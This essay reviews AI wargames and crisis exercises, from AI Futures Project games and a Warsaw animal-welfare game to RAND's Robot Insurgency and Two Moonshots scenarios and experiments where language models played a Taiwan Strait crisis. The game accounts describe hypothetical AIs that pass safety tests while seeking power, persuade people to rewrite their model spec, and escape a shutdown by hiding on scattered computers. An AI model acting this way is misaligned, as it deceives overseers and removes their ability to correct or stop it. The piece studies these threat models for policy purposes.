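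The authors reached these endings by writing the story one period at a time, not by tallying the results of games. They started with the period up to mid-2025 and continued until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. By their own account, they weren't trying to reach any particular ending. They wrote the extinction ending first, then added the other branch because they also wanted to depict a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that, at each point, the story was their best guess at what would most likely happen next.

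This method produces one detailed path, which can be unlikely as a whole even if every step is the most likely one available. A ten-step story in which each step has a 60 per cent chance, given the steps before it, has about a 0.6 per cent chance of coming true in full. The exercises may well have given the authors ideas, or shown them that some government would not behave as they had assumed, but that doesn't mean 25 games ended the way the scenario does.

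The one public statement about how often the games reach a particular ending is vague. In the episode description for the Win-Win Podcast's *Wargames, Superintelligence & Quitting OpenAI* (2025), an interview with Kokotajlo released on 3 April 2025, the hosts promised to explore why "so many of them end with one person taking over the world". These are the hosts' words rather than Kokotajlo's, and they give no number. "So many" could mean six games out of 25, or twenty. Still, the ending they singled out is not among the project's three.

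Kokotajlo has also given probabilities, but these are forecasts, not results of play. In the 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2026, he thought it more likely than not that people would lose control of AI under current race conditions. He ranked loss of control as the worst problem, followed by concentration of power and then a third world war. By then his team had published another scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree to slow down and let each other verify it. He calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. The team gives something like Plan A a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening, and Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 per cent even if it does.

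### A cautious America and a cautious China

Kwa has described two of the project's games. In the first, which used a scenario similar to Plan A, the American government was far more worried about AI, and far more competent, than the participants expected the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, the pause succeeded, and the humans won easily.

In the second game, "Optimal China", the Chinese government was the worried and competent one. It considered both human extinction and American dominance through AI unacceptable. The AI companies, Europe and the safety community behaved roughly as the players expected them to in reality, and this time the AIs won easily.

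Kwa explains the difference by each government's best alternative to a negotiated agreement, meaning what it could expect without a deal. The United States would basically win the race and accept some risk of AI takeover, while China would lose. So when the Americans offered to pause in the first game, China was happy with almost any terms that gave it a share of the future. It made a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil wouldn't support it because they were afraid to oppose the Americans. In the second game, the United States was ahead and stubborn, and China could offer nothing the Americans wanted.

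An example with invented numbers makes the asymmetry clearer. Let full control of the future be worth 1 and an AI takeover 0. Suppose the American government believes that racing carries a 30 per cent risk of takeover and otherwise ends in American control. Racing is then worth 0.7 to the Americans and nothing to China. A joint pause that cuts the risk to 10 per cent leaves 0.9 for the two to divide. The Americans gain from any deal that gives them more than about 78 per cent of the future (0.7 ÷ 0.9), and China gains from any deal that gives it any share.

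Now suppose that the American government puts the risk of takeover at 2 per cent and thinks a pause would lower it to 1 per cent. Racing is worth 0.98 to the Americans, so they want about 99 per cent of the future before they will sign. However worried China is, it can offer them little improvement over racing. China has reason to sign in both cases, so the result depends on how much the leading government fears a takeover.

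China could also try to make racing less attractive. If the Americans believed that China had an even chance of destroying their data centres before they finished, racing would be worth only 0.49 to them, and an offer of half of the future would be enough to persuade them to negotiate. Making this threat credible might start the war that both sides want to avoid.

Kokotajlo thought that China could have played more aggressively. He agreed that its position was difficult, but he wanted to replay the game with China pushing harder for a deal early on. The late start made that harder, since nine months is not long to change another government's mind about a technology that is helping it win.

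In the second game, non-nuclear missile strikes on data centres destroyed much of the world's computing power. Kwa doesn't say who launched them. The strikes didn't lead to a pause, but they made Taiwan more important, because each month of its chip production became a larger share of what was left. In *Intelligence Rising*, by contrast, the loss of Taiwan's factories slowed AI but usually didn't change the outcome. This may be partly because those games covered years, which gave companies time to buy chips from plants elsewhere.

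The two games come close to an alternative conditions game in Bartels's sense. But each condition was played only once, and the American role changed along with the Chinese one. The AI player also drew goals for each game, so the AI in the second may simply have been more dangerous. The bargaining argument is persuasive mainly because it makes sense without the games. The games add an example of experienced people trying to get round the problem from the Chinese side and failing.

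### Persuasion, and a shutdown that came too late

Kwa's main lesson from his second game was that an AI can effectively take over the world by persuasion quite early, when it is very good at persuading people but not yet superhuman. Once the AIs passed a certain level of capability, everyone who mattered strategically needed AI advisers to keep up with everyone else. The AIs then used any conflict between the humans to advance their own goals.

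The American companies tested their systems and found nothing wrong. According to Kwa, the tests mainly looked for flagrant misbehaviour. This AI wanted power but observed some ethical limits, so it would not have misbehaved flagrantly anyway. Kwa doesn't know of good tests for power-seeking or persuasion in real systems either, because realistic environments for them are difficult to build.

Persuasion also threatened one safeguard, the document in which an AI company sets out how its systems should behave, often called a model spec. The players used OpenAI's current spec as a reference. An AI that follows its spec and lets people correct it seems fairly safe even if its underlying goals are wrong, but the people who write the spec also take advice from the AI. Over time, it can persuade them to rewrite the spec to reflect its own values, and then follow the new version exactly.

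One reader of Kwa's account objected that the game had too few AIs. Copies of the same model can have thousands of different goals, because much of what an AI tries to do comes from its operator's instructions. Another participant replied that computing power was very unevenly spread. The AIs in OpenAI's data centres made up 20 per cent of all AIs at the start and just over half at one point, and they all had essentially the same instructions. The five largest groups controlled about 90 per cent of the world's computing power, money and access to powerful people. If the real world were less concentrated than that, a single AI player acting for a few big factions would represent it less well.

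Another game ended badly although the players did what many people would recommend. In *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, a post for the newsletter The Real AI, a participant recalls an exercise in Washington based on the premises of *AI 2027*. Well-known AI thinkers and former senior officials attended. The AI went rogue unmistakably, and the governments responded by shutting AI down internationally and unplugging the servers. But they needed a few months to do it properly, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few scattered computers.

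The game stopped at that point. In discussion, the players largely agreed that they had lost, because the escaped AI would probably find some way to expand, whether by hacking, by manipulating people, or by a method they hadn't thought of. A tally would count this game as an AI takeover, but the players never played those moves, so the result is their informed guess about what would have happened next.

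The participant also thought the players had made a mistake by unplugging every AI that might have been able to compete with the rogue one. People who favour keeping such defenders argue that well-behaved AIs could fight as hard for control as hostile ones, so the larger side would win. The participant replies that the defenders might have to be very capable and largely free of human supervision, so relying on them would also mean handing power to AI.

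A pause that began before any AI had escaped worked easily in Kwa's first game, while a shutdown that began afterwards failed in the Washington game. Similarly, in *Intelligence Rising*, early pauses often helped, but no team was willing to wait at the end. These games differed in too many ways to show that timing was the cause, but it plausibly was, because stopping research does nothing about a copy that has already escaped.

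### A pause collapses in Warsaw

Most players in these games had come to think about AI. In September 2025, 19 leaders of the animal welfare movement played a version in Warsaw to find out whether their campaigns would still work in a world with AGI. Sentient Futures, which works for the welfare of all sentient beings, organised the game and describes it in *AGI × Animals Wargame*. It had first run the AI Futures Project's exercise unchanged to learn how it worked. It then wrote an animal welfare scenario, ran that at another event, and revised the game again for Warsaw.

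The Warsaw game had four rounds and lasted three hours. The roles included governments, AI companies, meat producers, makers of alternative proteins, campaigners, funders and the media. The story began in January 2029, with J. D. Vance as president of the United States. China was introducing an AI-managed system for raising caged chickens at home and in parts of Africa. After the second round, the players learned that American companies had developed AGI.

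The race between the two powers soon overshadowed the chickens. The United States tightened its controls on chip exports. China sped up its own chip production and made a deal with the European Union for components. At some point there was a short-lived agreement to pause AI. China then began to stockpile food to prepare for war, and by the last turn the alliances and signs of mobilisation pointed strongly to a third world war.

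No world war had broken out when the game stopped. A deal had failed and a crisis was getting worse, so whether someone counts the run as a war depends on how they think it would have continued. Sentient Futures doesn't explain why the pause collapsed, but the American government in the game had put AI dominance first and taken a hard line on China from the beginning. That fits Kwa's explanation that a pause depends on the leading country wanting one.

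One participant was struck that both iterations of the animal welfare game ended with escalation between the United States and China and with animal welfare sidelined. Sentient Futures also reports that all of its runs moved towards conflict between the great powers. Two or three games by the same organisers, with closely related rules and scenarios, are not much evidence that the real race would go the same way. They do show that this kind of game tends strongly towards the race, because the story turned to chips and war even though the players were there to discuss animals and the organisers had rewritten the scenario around animals.

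The template may partly explain that. A game that began as a simulation of the AI race gives the American and Chinese players the most powerful moves, and the others have to react to them. Sentient Futures said that next time it would require players to devote more of their actions to animals instead of the race. It also warned that the game was limited by how well players could think like their characters, and most of these players knew far more about farming and campaigning than about what a Chinese leader would do after a broken treaty.

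Some smaller events in Warsaw are more informative than the ending. Campaigners organised a strike of vegan employees at a large AI company over the use of its technology in animal farming. The strike worked for a while, but once the company had AGI, it could replace the strikers, and the American government ordered it to fire them. Civil servants or soldiers who refuse an order could be replaced in the same way, which is central to the fear that AI will make it easier to seize a government.

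### Coups and rule by one person

Reports on *Intelligence Rising* describe no pattern of regime collapse. It comes up more often in the free-form exercises, though usually as an attempt or a threat.

One route starts inside an AI company. In Kwa's second game, a power struggle broke out at an American lab, and it mattered who physically controlled the computers and who wrote the system prompt, the standing instructions that an AI receives from its operator. To the extent that the AIs in that game wanted to follow their spec, they put principles such as human rights first and obeying the system prompt second. An enormous AI workforce was therefore supposed to obey whoever wrote the prompt, unless that conflicted with those principles. A plotter who controls the prompt needs far fewer people than a traditional coup does, since a traditional coup depends on officers and officials, some of whom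 may refuse to go along.

On Lawfare's podcast in August 2026, Kokotajlo said that a chief executive with an army of perfectly obedient superintelligences might be able to take over the country, or to "puppet the United States government". The president could still be in the White House, and elections could still take place. The "one person taking over the world" in the Win-Win Podcast's description would presumably have to overcome his own government first, so at least some of those uncounted games probably included a regime collapse of this kind.

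Another route is popular revolt. *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, written by one of the players, describes a 2026 test in Berkeley of The Endgame, a three-round game by D. Scott Phoenix. About 40 people took part, in teams of about three that played the American government, China, AI companies, investors, the AI and "The Public". The United States and China went to war early on. The Public did little except grumble and worry for two rounds, then launched "some sort of coup", in the player's words, against the American government. The game ended without settling whether the coup had succeeded.

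It is hard to learn much about real unrest from the Public's coup. Phoenix had kept the rules simple so that he could teach the game quickly, and players had no budgets, troops or other resources to spend. A team could declare a cyberattack or a new model, and the game master decided what came of it. The coup therefore required no resources and had no defined odds. The Public's three players may also have started it out of boredom, since they had had nothing to do for two rounds. The author considers the coup a failure of design, and would prefer a large public with votes, small businesses and leaders of its own.

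A rival state could also bring a government down from outside. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that China and Russia might fear that American superintelligences would undermine their governments, assassinate their leaders or set off revolutions. In the hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, the Chinese government falls in a bloodless coup after its own AI has betrayed it. *AI 2027* presents this as part of its story, not as something that players had done. The fear matters even if no such coup ever succeeds, because a government that expects to be overthrown has a reason to attack first.

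This table lists the free-form games whose participants or organisers have described both the course of events and any struggle inside a country.

| Game | How it ended | Struggle inside a country |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious American government (Kwa) | Deal to pause; humans won | None reported |
| Cautious Chinese government (Kwa) | AI takeover | Power struggle at an American AI company |
| Washington exercise | Worldwide shutdown, then AI takeover in the players' judgment | None reported |
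| Warsaw, Sentient Futures | Pause collapsed; world war approaching | Attempt to assassinate the American president |
| The Endgame, Berkeley | War between the United States and China early on | Coup attempt, unresolved |

Three of the five games had a serious struggle inside the United States, but none had a confirmed change of regime. The attempted assassin in Warsaw was an animal welfare donor who had "gone rogue" after the government revoked the charitable status of several organisations, and the government survived the attempt. Five games are far too few to estimate how often such events occur, particularly since people are more likely to write about dramatic games.

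Regime collapse may also be more common in the games than in the reports, because organisers can easily record it as something else. If AI advisers have persuaded a cabinet to do whatever the advisers want, the government has effectively fallen, but an organiser will probably record an "AI takeover". If a chief executive uses AI to control the president and then defeats China, the organiser may record an American victory.

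The choice of roles has the opposite effect. Most of these games have no generals, rival party leaders or secret police who could plot a coup. When two or three friendly people share the role of the American government, they tend to cooperate, and the Chinese leadership is often one or two players with no domestic rivals to fear. A government in such a game can lose to a foreign rival or an AI, but players have little opportunity to overthrow it from within. To study regime collapse, an organiser would have to give some players the motive and means to betray their own side.

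## RAND's crisis exercises for policymakers

In RAND's main series of AI exercises, all the participants play members of one government, usually the US National Security Council's Principals Committee, and have two hours to agree on their advice to the president. No one plays an opposing side, and participants cannot betray their own.

RAND runs these sessions on its Infinite Potential platform. The method, known as "The Day After", is much older and comes from studies of nuclear proliferation. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes how researchers adapted it in 1995 to cover attacks on computer networks. In the scenario, set around the year 2000, Iran was in conflict with the United States and its allies, and Saudi Arabia was under threat. RAND ran that exercise six times in five months, revising it along the way.

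Smith and colleagues think the method suits AGI because its effects could be so large, and are so hard to foresee, that the US government will probably make policy mainly in response to crises rather than in advance. A government can still prepare for those crises, so RAND wants to know what officials would try to find out first, what capabilities they would lack, and which plans they would wish somebody had already written.

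### Two hours and two turns

Participants need no preparation, so organizers can repeat an exercise with many groups and recruit busy people. The 52 runs that Girven counted totaled more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours per run, that is about 700 player slots, or 13 to 14 people per run.

The role-play is light, so someone who plays the Treasury secretary should represent the Treasury's interests but doesn't have to imitate any real secretary. Apart from the changes described in the scenario, participants assume that politics, technology and the country's weak points are much as they are today. They discuss prepared courses of action, which are presented as the work of their imaginary staff. Some sessions end with "backcasting", in which the group works backwards from the crisis to ask what could have prevented it or reduced its effects.

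The designers write the second turn in advance, so a group that sends warships towards Taiwan gets the same second briefing as a group that phones Beijing and offers to share intelligence. The session ends once the committee has sent its advice to a president whom nobody plays, before anyone could act on it. These exercises therefore produce recommendations and lists of missing information. Unlike the games in the previous sections, they can't end in war, a deal or AI takeover.

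The results of a Day After exercise depend heavily on the notes. The notetaker writes down the issues, capabilities and "playbooks" (prepared plans for a type of emergency) that participants ask for, and those that their discussion only implies. RAND analysts who watched the session then go through the notes and compare runs. If a participant asks which power stations the government could disconnect, an analyst may reasonably infer that the country needs an inventory of vulnerable power stations, even though the participant didn't ask for one. The analysts' judgment therefore helps to determine what the participants are recorded as wanting, much as the facilitator's judgment determines what a move achieves in a free-form game.

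### Robot Insurgency: an attack without a culprit

RAND's Robot Insurgency report, published in October 2025, covers four runs of an exercise held over two months beginning that spring. In the first turn, a huge cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and the control systems of water and power networks. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and intelligence agencies report similar attacks around the world, but nobody knows who is responsible.

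The second turn is set a week later. The culprits turn out to be uncontrolled AI agents, which by then are spreading through the world's digital systems. They don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

Fifty people took part, and the groups differed a good deal.

| Participants | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former US government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
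| Current or former US government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |

Only the fourth group consisted entirely of people with government experience, and two-thirds of all participants were analysts, but the officials included former deputy secretaries. RAND invited people from the defence, state, treasury and commerce departments and from the intelligence agencies. It started with offices that deal with AI or national security, then added people whom invitees and its own experts recommended. Smith and colleagues usually say how many groups raised a point but not which ones, so a reader can't check whether the officials in the fourth group wanted something different from the junior analysts in the third.

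The participants' advice depended on who they thought had launched the attack. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted an assertive response that would also prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they thought the United States might need a broad coalition, preferably including China. If it was a rogue AI, they thought Washington would have to work with Beijing to lock down networks before the agents spread further.

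The participants saw these responses as mutually exclusive, since a government can hardly mobilise against China in the South China Sea while asking it for deep cooperation on computer networks. To illustrate the problem with invented numbers, suppose the only suspects are China and a rogue AI. Mobilising against China does no harm if China is guilty, but 10 units of harm if the AI is, because the United States has then antagonised the partner it needs most. Cooperating with China does no harm if the AI is guilty and 6 units if China is. Taking only defensive measures while waiting for better evidence does 3 units of harm in either case.

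Under these assumptions, a committee should cooperate if it puts the chance of Chinese guilt below 50 per cent, mobilise if it puts the chance above 70 per cent, and wait if its estimate falls in between. An intelligence report that raised the estimate from 45 to 75 per cent would move the committee from cooperating to mobilising, even though its values and aims hadn't changed.

Participants found some steps that made sense whoever was responsible. The government could strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and plan how to disable dangerous robots and drones. But waiting is harder when more attacks may be coming. Participants in all four runs worried about this, and said the uncertainty would push them towards more aggressive responses and disruptive preventive measures.

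The report's main finding is that the United States needs to be able to identify an attacker quickly. This finding comes partly from the exercise's design, because the designers withheld the attacker's identity and asked participants how to respond to the uncertainty. Participants would naturally want to know who was responsible. Their belief that a wrong guess would close off the right response is more informative, although the courses of action they were discussing may have encouraged it.

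### What the committees didn't have

Every group wanted to shut down infected machines and cut critical infrastructure off from the attack, but doubted that the government could. The participants didn't know which systems were most vulnerable or how to take them offline safely, so they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical infrastructure sectors. A selective shutdown would need help from the companies that make and operate the machines, some of them abroad. Some participants suggested building physical switches into robots and vehicles, since a shutdown command might not work on a compromised system. Two groups considered how this would work in practice and raised concerns about security and civil rights.

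Participants also wanted to capture copies of the AI and study them quickly. Many noted that private companies employ most of the people who could do this, so the government would need its own experts or an arrangement with the AI labs that it could use at short notice.

In the second turn, all four groups wanted to attack the rogue agents but didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. There were no rules of engagement for such an opponent. One group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and data networks the government would need to organise a response.

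Many participants thought it might be almost impossible to respond effectively to a rogue AI that had spread so far. The players in the free-form Washington game reached a similar judgment when they shut down the world's AI too late and concluded that they had lost. But the two judgments aren't independent evidence that a late response fails, because the Washington players guessed what the escaped AI would do next, and RAND's designers had put the agents everywhere before the second turn began.

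The Washington game also led to an argument about whether to keep some AI running as a defence. In every run of Robot Insurgency, at least some participants thought the country would need AI to defend itself against AI-enabled attacks, and they wanted plans to keep developing it during the emergency. This is hard to combine with a wide shutdown, and a real committee would have to decide which data centres to spare while unsure which the agents had already entered.

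Two groups discussed what to tell the public, but neither reached agreement. Some participants wanted a kind of civil defence in which people might destroy potentially dangerous robots. Others feared that vigilantes would smash machines the country needed to recover.

All four groups said in the second turn that the United States would have to cooperate with other countries, including China, and that setting up a back channel to Beijing in advance would help. Participants also asked for ways to deter China and other states from exploiting the chaos, which would mean threatening Beijing while asking for its help.

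### Two Moonshots: race or entente

The Two Moonshots scenario, which RAND ran six times, makes the two powers competitors, whereas Robot Insurgency gives them a common enemy. In Two Moonshots, China has a $200 billion crash programme that is supposed to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, an American company asks for support and says it has reached AGI because it has crossed a performance threshold.

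Participants first had to decide what to believe, since China's timetable depends on AGI being possible within a year and the American company has an interest in making its system sound important. Predd and colleagues report that participants wanted the government to be able to test such claims itself.

The participants also disagreed about what it would mean to come second. Some believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage, and they wanted faster and more aggressive action, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. The definition of AGI mattered a lot to this disagreement. For example, a commerce secretary who understands AGI as software that does office work as well as a good employee could let Congress debate the company's request for months. A defence secretary who thinks AGI will design its own successors within weeks couldn't wait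 that long. The two may argue about procedure for some time before noticing that they define AGI differently.

Participants who wanted to race considered options such as providing more capital to AI companies, loosening energy regulation, and giving the companies access to data they couldn't otherwise get, some of it classified. They also considered measures to hold back China's progress. Some of these options could help American AI while making a crisis between the United States and China more dangerous. How seriously participants took them depended on how large and lasting an advantage they expected from being first.

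Participants who worried more about the safety of the technology were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an "entente" with China, an understanding between rivals short of an alliance. This fits the bargaining argument from the free-form games, in which a pause depended on how much the leading country feared an AI takeover. Seeing the same division in a different format is useful, but the report's key takeaways don't give the number of participants on each side, so we can't infer from the exercise which policy a real committee would be likely to choose.

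Nationalisation isn't among the key takeaways either. They include a recommendation for a framework through which the government and AI companies could work together as the technology becomes more powerful. In *Intelligence Rising*, by contrast, American teams did try to take over companies, usually near the end. The difference may be due more to the scenario than to the players. In RAND's scenario, the company asks the government for help, so partnership is the obvious answer. Nationalisation might have looked more attractive if the company had refused to cooperate or had hidden its system from Washington.

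The order of events could also affect the participants' advice. Every group hears about the Chinese programme before it hears from the American company, so participants are already thinking about a race when they judge the company's request. RAND could test this by reversing the two briefings for half of the groups. If the groups that heard from the company first were more interested in an entente, this would suggest that the order had an effect.

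### Later scenarios

RAND's later reports apply the same method to other emergencies. In the Viral Uplift scenario, a pandemic coincides with a race among several states and other groups to acquire similar AI-designed biological weapons. Participants in the ten runs disagreed about whether AI merely strengthens existing biological threats or changes them fundamentally, and about whether the government should restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them. Shenk and colleagues write that the advice also depended on the thresholds for escalation and deterrence. The participants' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which would also help against a natural outbreak.

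RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* comes closest to the subject of regime collapse. It covers seven games that RAND ran between June 2025 and April 2026. In the games, China runs a coordinated influence campaign that exploits American anger about lost jobs and unsafe AI and then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players struggled to tell protest from foreign interference and to identify those responsible in time to respond. They thought the campaign worked because its audience already distrusted the government and the AI companies, rather than because the messages were especially convincing.

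The designers wrote the unrest into the scenario, so these games provide no evidence of how likely it is or whether it could bring down a government. They do add a practical detail missing from the coup stories in free-form games, which is that state and local officials might face the campaign first, without clear communication with federal agencies or much understanding of the AI systems involved.

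In each of the three European sessions, held in Germany, the Netherlands and France, 15 to 20 officials played ministers. In the scenario, criminals are using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that the government has backed and funded, for large-scale cyberattacks. At first the ministers have some leverage over the developer, although using it means admitting that they backed a dangerous product. In the second turn, an equally capable rival model appears with few safeguards. It is open-weight, so anyone can download and run it, and pressuring FlowGPT's developer no longer solves the problem.

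The fixed second turn is useful here because it forces every group to think beyond the most convenient solution. RAND reports that officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis, since no one had agreed on a threshold beforehand. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of the model's risks. They wanted international arrangements that governments could activate quickly, because negotiations were too slow once the crisis had begun. Late negotiations also failed in *Intelligence Rising*, where players were bargaining with a rival who might cheat, but the European officials worried about speed even among allies.

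RAND has since extended its exercises beyond governments. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) draws on five tabletop exercises, interviews and published research to examine how businesses and civil society could reduce AI's risks where governments act too slowly.

### Breakwater and the case for striking first

An advisory committee can recommend an attack on Chinese data centres, but the exercise ends before anyone faces the consequences. RAND has developed separate games about relations between states. *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes one about how national leaders behave under economic, military and cultural pressure while AGI is being built and introduced into their societies.

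Breakwater, which RAND presented in April 2026, focuses more narrowly on what RAND calls preventive actions, meaning attacks on a rival's AI industry by military force, cyber warfare or other means outside normal peacetime politics. A state might attack to gain the lead, or to stop its rival from reaching AGI first. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) examines when competitors would resort to such attacks, how their beliefs about the pace of AI affect the risks they take, and what makes the rivalry more or less stable. RAND describes its results as initial observations and hypotheses from early plays, so they are not yet evidence of what usually happens.

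An example with invented numbers helps explain why beliefs about timing could matter so much. Losing the race would do a government 100 units of harm, starting a fight would do it 40, and a strike would certainly stop the rival. The government can strike now or wait a year. If it waits, the rival may finish first. If the rival doesn't finish, there is a 25 per cent chance that the two sides reach a deal during the year, and otherwise the government strikes at the end of the year.

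Let *q* be the chance that the rival finishes within the year. A government that strikes now loses 40. One that waits loses 100 if the rival finishes and otherwise an average of 30 (a 75 per cent chance of losing 40), so its expected loss is 30 + 70*q*. Waiting is therefore better only if *q* is below one in seven, or about 14 per cent. A government that puts *q* at 5 per cent will wait, because it expects to lose 33.5 by waiting, but one that puts *q* at 30 per cent expects to lose 51 and will strike.

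The case for waiting is stronger when a deal is more likely. If the chance of a deal within the year rises to 50 per cent, the expected loss from waiting is 20 + 80*q*, and the government should wait as long as *q* is below 25 per cent. Real strikes may also fail or provoke retaliation, which is another reason to wait. But a government can be wrong about *q*, and a false report that its rival is months away from AGI could start a war over a system that was years away. Participants in Two Moonshots asked for a way to check technical claims quickly. They may not have had this risk in mind, but good information about China's progress could prevent an attack as well as help the United States compete.

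This calculation assumes that one government decides whether to strike while the other continues its research, but the rival may expect the strike and attack first. In RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a mathematical model without human players, mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium, even though cooperation would produce the most economic growth.

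A game can test whether people behave as such calculations suggest. To isolate the effect of timelines, an organiser would tell some groups that the rival is a year from AGI and others that it is ten years away, and keep everything else the same. *Intelligence Rising* doesn't provide that comparison. In quite a few games, the runners-up attacked when the leader was about to finish, but by then global stability was usually low, trust was gone, and few turns remained. Any of these could have contributed to the attack.

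### Advice without an opponent

In an open-ended game, one group may face a stolen model while another faces a blockade of Taiwan, so it is hard to tell whether they acted differently because of their views or their circumstances. RAND avoids this problem by using a fixed script, which presents every group with the same events. Robot Insurgency shows which fact would change the participants' minds about China, and that they would want a back channel before they needed one. These findings are more useful to an official writing a contingency plan than an account of a game in which diplomacy happened to fail.

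All four groups wanted to work with Beijing against the rogue AI, but no one played China, so no one could refuse, ask for American chips in return, or suspect that the whole story was a trick. Players in *Intelligence Rising* and the free-form games could turn down a deal or cheat on it. RAND's exercises can show that the American side might want to cooperate, but not whether China would want the same or keep its word.

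Earlier decisions also have no lasting effect in the script. A committee that blamed China in the first turn and recommended mobilising around Taiwan learns a week later that China was innocent, and can then recommend close cooperation. If players had acted as China's leaders, they would have seen the mobilisation and might have moved their own forces, cut communications, or demanded an American withdrawal before discussing AI. The exercise probably makes recovering from a wrong accusation look easier than it would be, which is a serious limitation because the main finding is about the danger of blaming the wrong attacker.

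Smith and colleagues plan to run Robot Insurgency again with changes. Some participants may be able to identify the attacker quickly, or may play a version in which the country has already invested in protecting its infrastructure, and others may get ready-made playbooks to criticise. RAND could test whether faster attribution makes a committee less likely to mobilise against China by giving it to some groups and withholding it from otherwise similar ones. To find out whether the crisis would then stay peaceful, RAND would also have to have a second group play China's leaders in another room, and tell each group what the other had decided before the second turn.

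## Controlled wargame experiments and games played by language models

Comparing fast and slow attribution in Robot Insurgency would make it what Bartels calls an alternative conditions game. Such a game becomes an experiment if the organiser also assigns groups to versions at random and decides before play which choices to record and how to classify them. If the two sets of groups then behave more differently than chance would explain, the feature that differed between the versions is the likely cause.

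Randomisation matters because groups of players differ. If officials played the version with quick attribution and students played the other, a difference in their advice might come from the information or from the players' experience. Assigning groups by coin toss spreads officials, hawks and forceful talkers across both versions, fairly evenly if there are enough groups. Fixing the classification in advance also matters, because an organiser who searches fifty recorded details for a difference between the groups will usually find one that arose by chance.

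### An AI weapon in the Taiwan Strait

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) used such a design for a crisis between the United States and China. The design comes from *Wargaming for International Relations*, a 2022 article by Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider, and Schneider worked on both papers. The game is about an AI weapon in a naval crisis, not a race to build advanced AI, but it is still a useful example of a controlled wargame that both people and language models played.

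The human players were 214 national security experts in 48 teams, acting as deputy cabinet officials in a fictional 2026. In the scenario, Chinese militia boats are crowding an American carrier group near Taiwan, and the group's commander wants permission to switch on a defence system that uses AI to pick targets and can also fire by itself. Each team advises the president by selecting orders from a list of seven, ranging from holding fire at all costs to firing at nearby Chinese vessels.

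Two facts about the weapon vary at random, giving four combinations. In tests it has assessed threats correctly either 70 to 85 per cent of the time or 95 to 99 per cent. Its crew has either basic training, mostly on computers, or thorough training under realistic stress. In the second move, every team learns that the president used the weapon, regardless of the team's advice, and that it killed people on the Chinese boats. China then either uses the incident to claim control of the seas and air around Taiwan, or calls for calm and withdraws its boats, also at random. The teams tick their responses on a second list. The two lists contain 21 possible actions in total.

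China's behaviour had a statistically significant effect on what the human teams chose, but the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training did not. Surprisingly, the experts treated a system that might misjudge nearly a third of threats much like one that rarely erred. But with about 24 teams on each side of the comparison, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. As in RAND's exercises, the second move was fixed, so no team could start or prevent a war.

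Lamparth and colleagues then gave the game to three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, all now several generations old. A single model played a whole team. It received the briefing and a description of six players, wrote a discussion between them of about 1,050 words for each move, and ticked the boxes on their behalf. Ten simulated teams played each of the eight combinations of weapon, crew and Chinese behaviour, making 80 games per set-up.

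| | Human teams | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions with no significant difference from humans in frequency, out of 21 | – | 16 | 10 | 9 |
| Crew training changed choices | No | Yes | No | No |
| China's behaviour changed choices | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chance of aggressive second move after aggressive first | 94% | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| Chance of aggressive second move after de-escalatory first | 65% | 85% | 73% | 86% |

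The more capable models were no closer to the humans, at least in how often they chose each action. The percentages for aggression call for some caution because Lamparth and colleagues classed 12 of the 14 options in the second move as aggressive, including gathering foreign intelligence and deterring China to preserve the status quo. They acknowledge that the classification is subjective and use it only to compare players. By that measure, human teams that began cautiously were the most likely to stay cautious.

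Some of the models' other habits would be a serious problem in any game about leaders. The simulated officials spoke about once each and almost always agreed, even when instructed to disagree more. Describing every member of a team as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath made no statistically significant difference to the team's choices. Longer discussions did make the teams more aggressive, even though the length of a discussion has nothing to do with the crisis.

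Instructions could also have odd effects. The president's three priorities were to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation, in that order. Adding them to the briefing made GPT-3.5 more likely to order fire on Chinese vessels, by 17 percentage points, even though the list included avoiding escalation. Perhaps the first priority outweighed the third.

### Two councils, one game each

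A game at George Mason University in December 2023 used a version of the same Stanford scenario and let China respond. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes two American committees that faced the crisis in parallel, one made up of people and the other with GPT-4 playing every member. University staff played China and responded to each committee separately.

The human committee threatened force, launched cyber operations, imposed broad sanctions and escorted ships through the Chinese blockade. When China attacked an American satellite, the committee called it an act of war. GPT-4 recommended high-level diplomacy and looked into legal remedies for the satellite attack. China backed down against the humans, but it attacked the Kinmen and Matsu islands when playing against GPT-4, to prepare for an invasion of Taiwan.

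Jaffer and Jones suggest that the humans' readiness to confront China discouraged the invasion. That may be right, but each committee played only once. The China team consisted of Americans, and it wasn't fully separated from the human committee's discussions, so its members may have known more about that committee than about the other one. GPT-4 also ignored some questions, which the staff chose not to repeat in order to keep the game realistic, so some of its apparent caution may have been missing answers.

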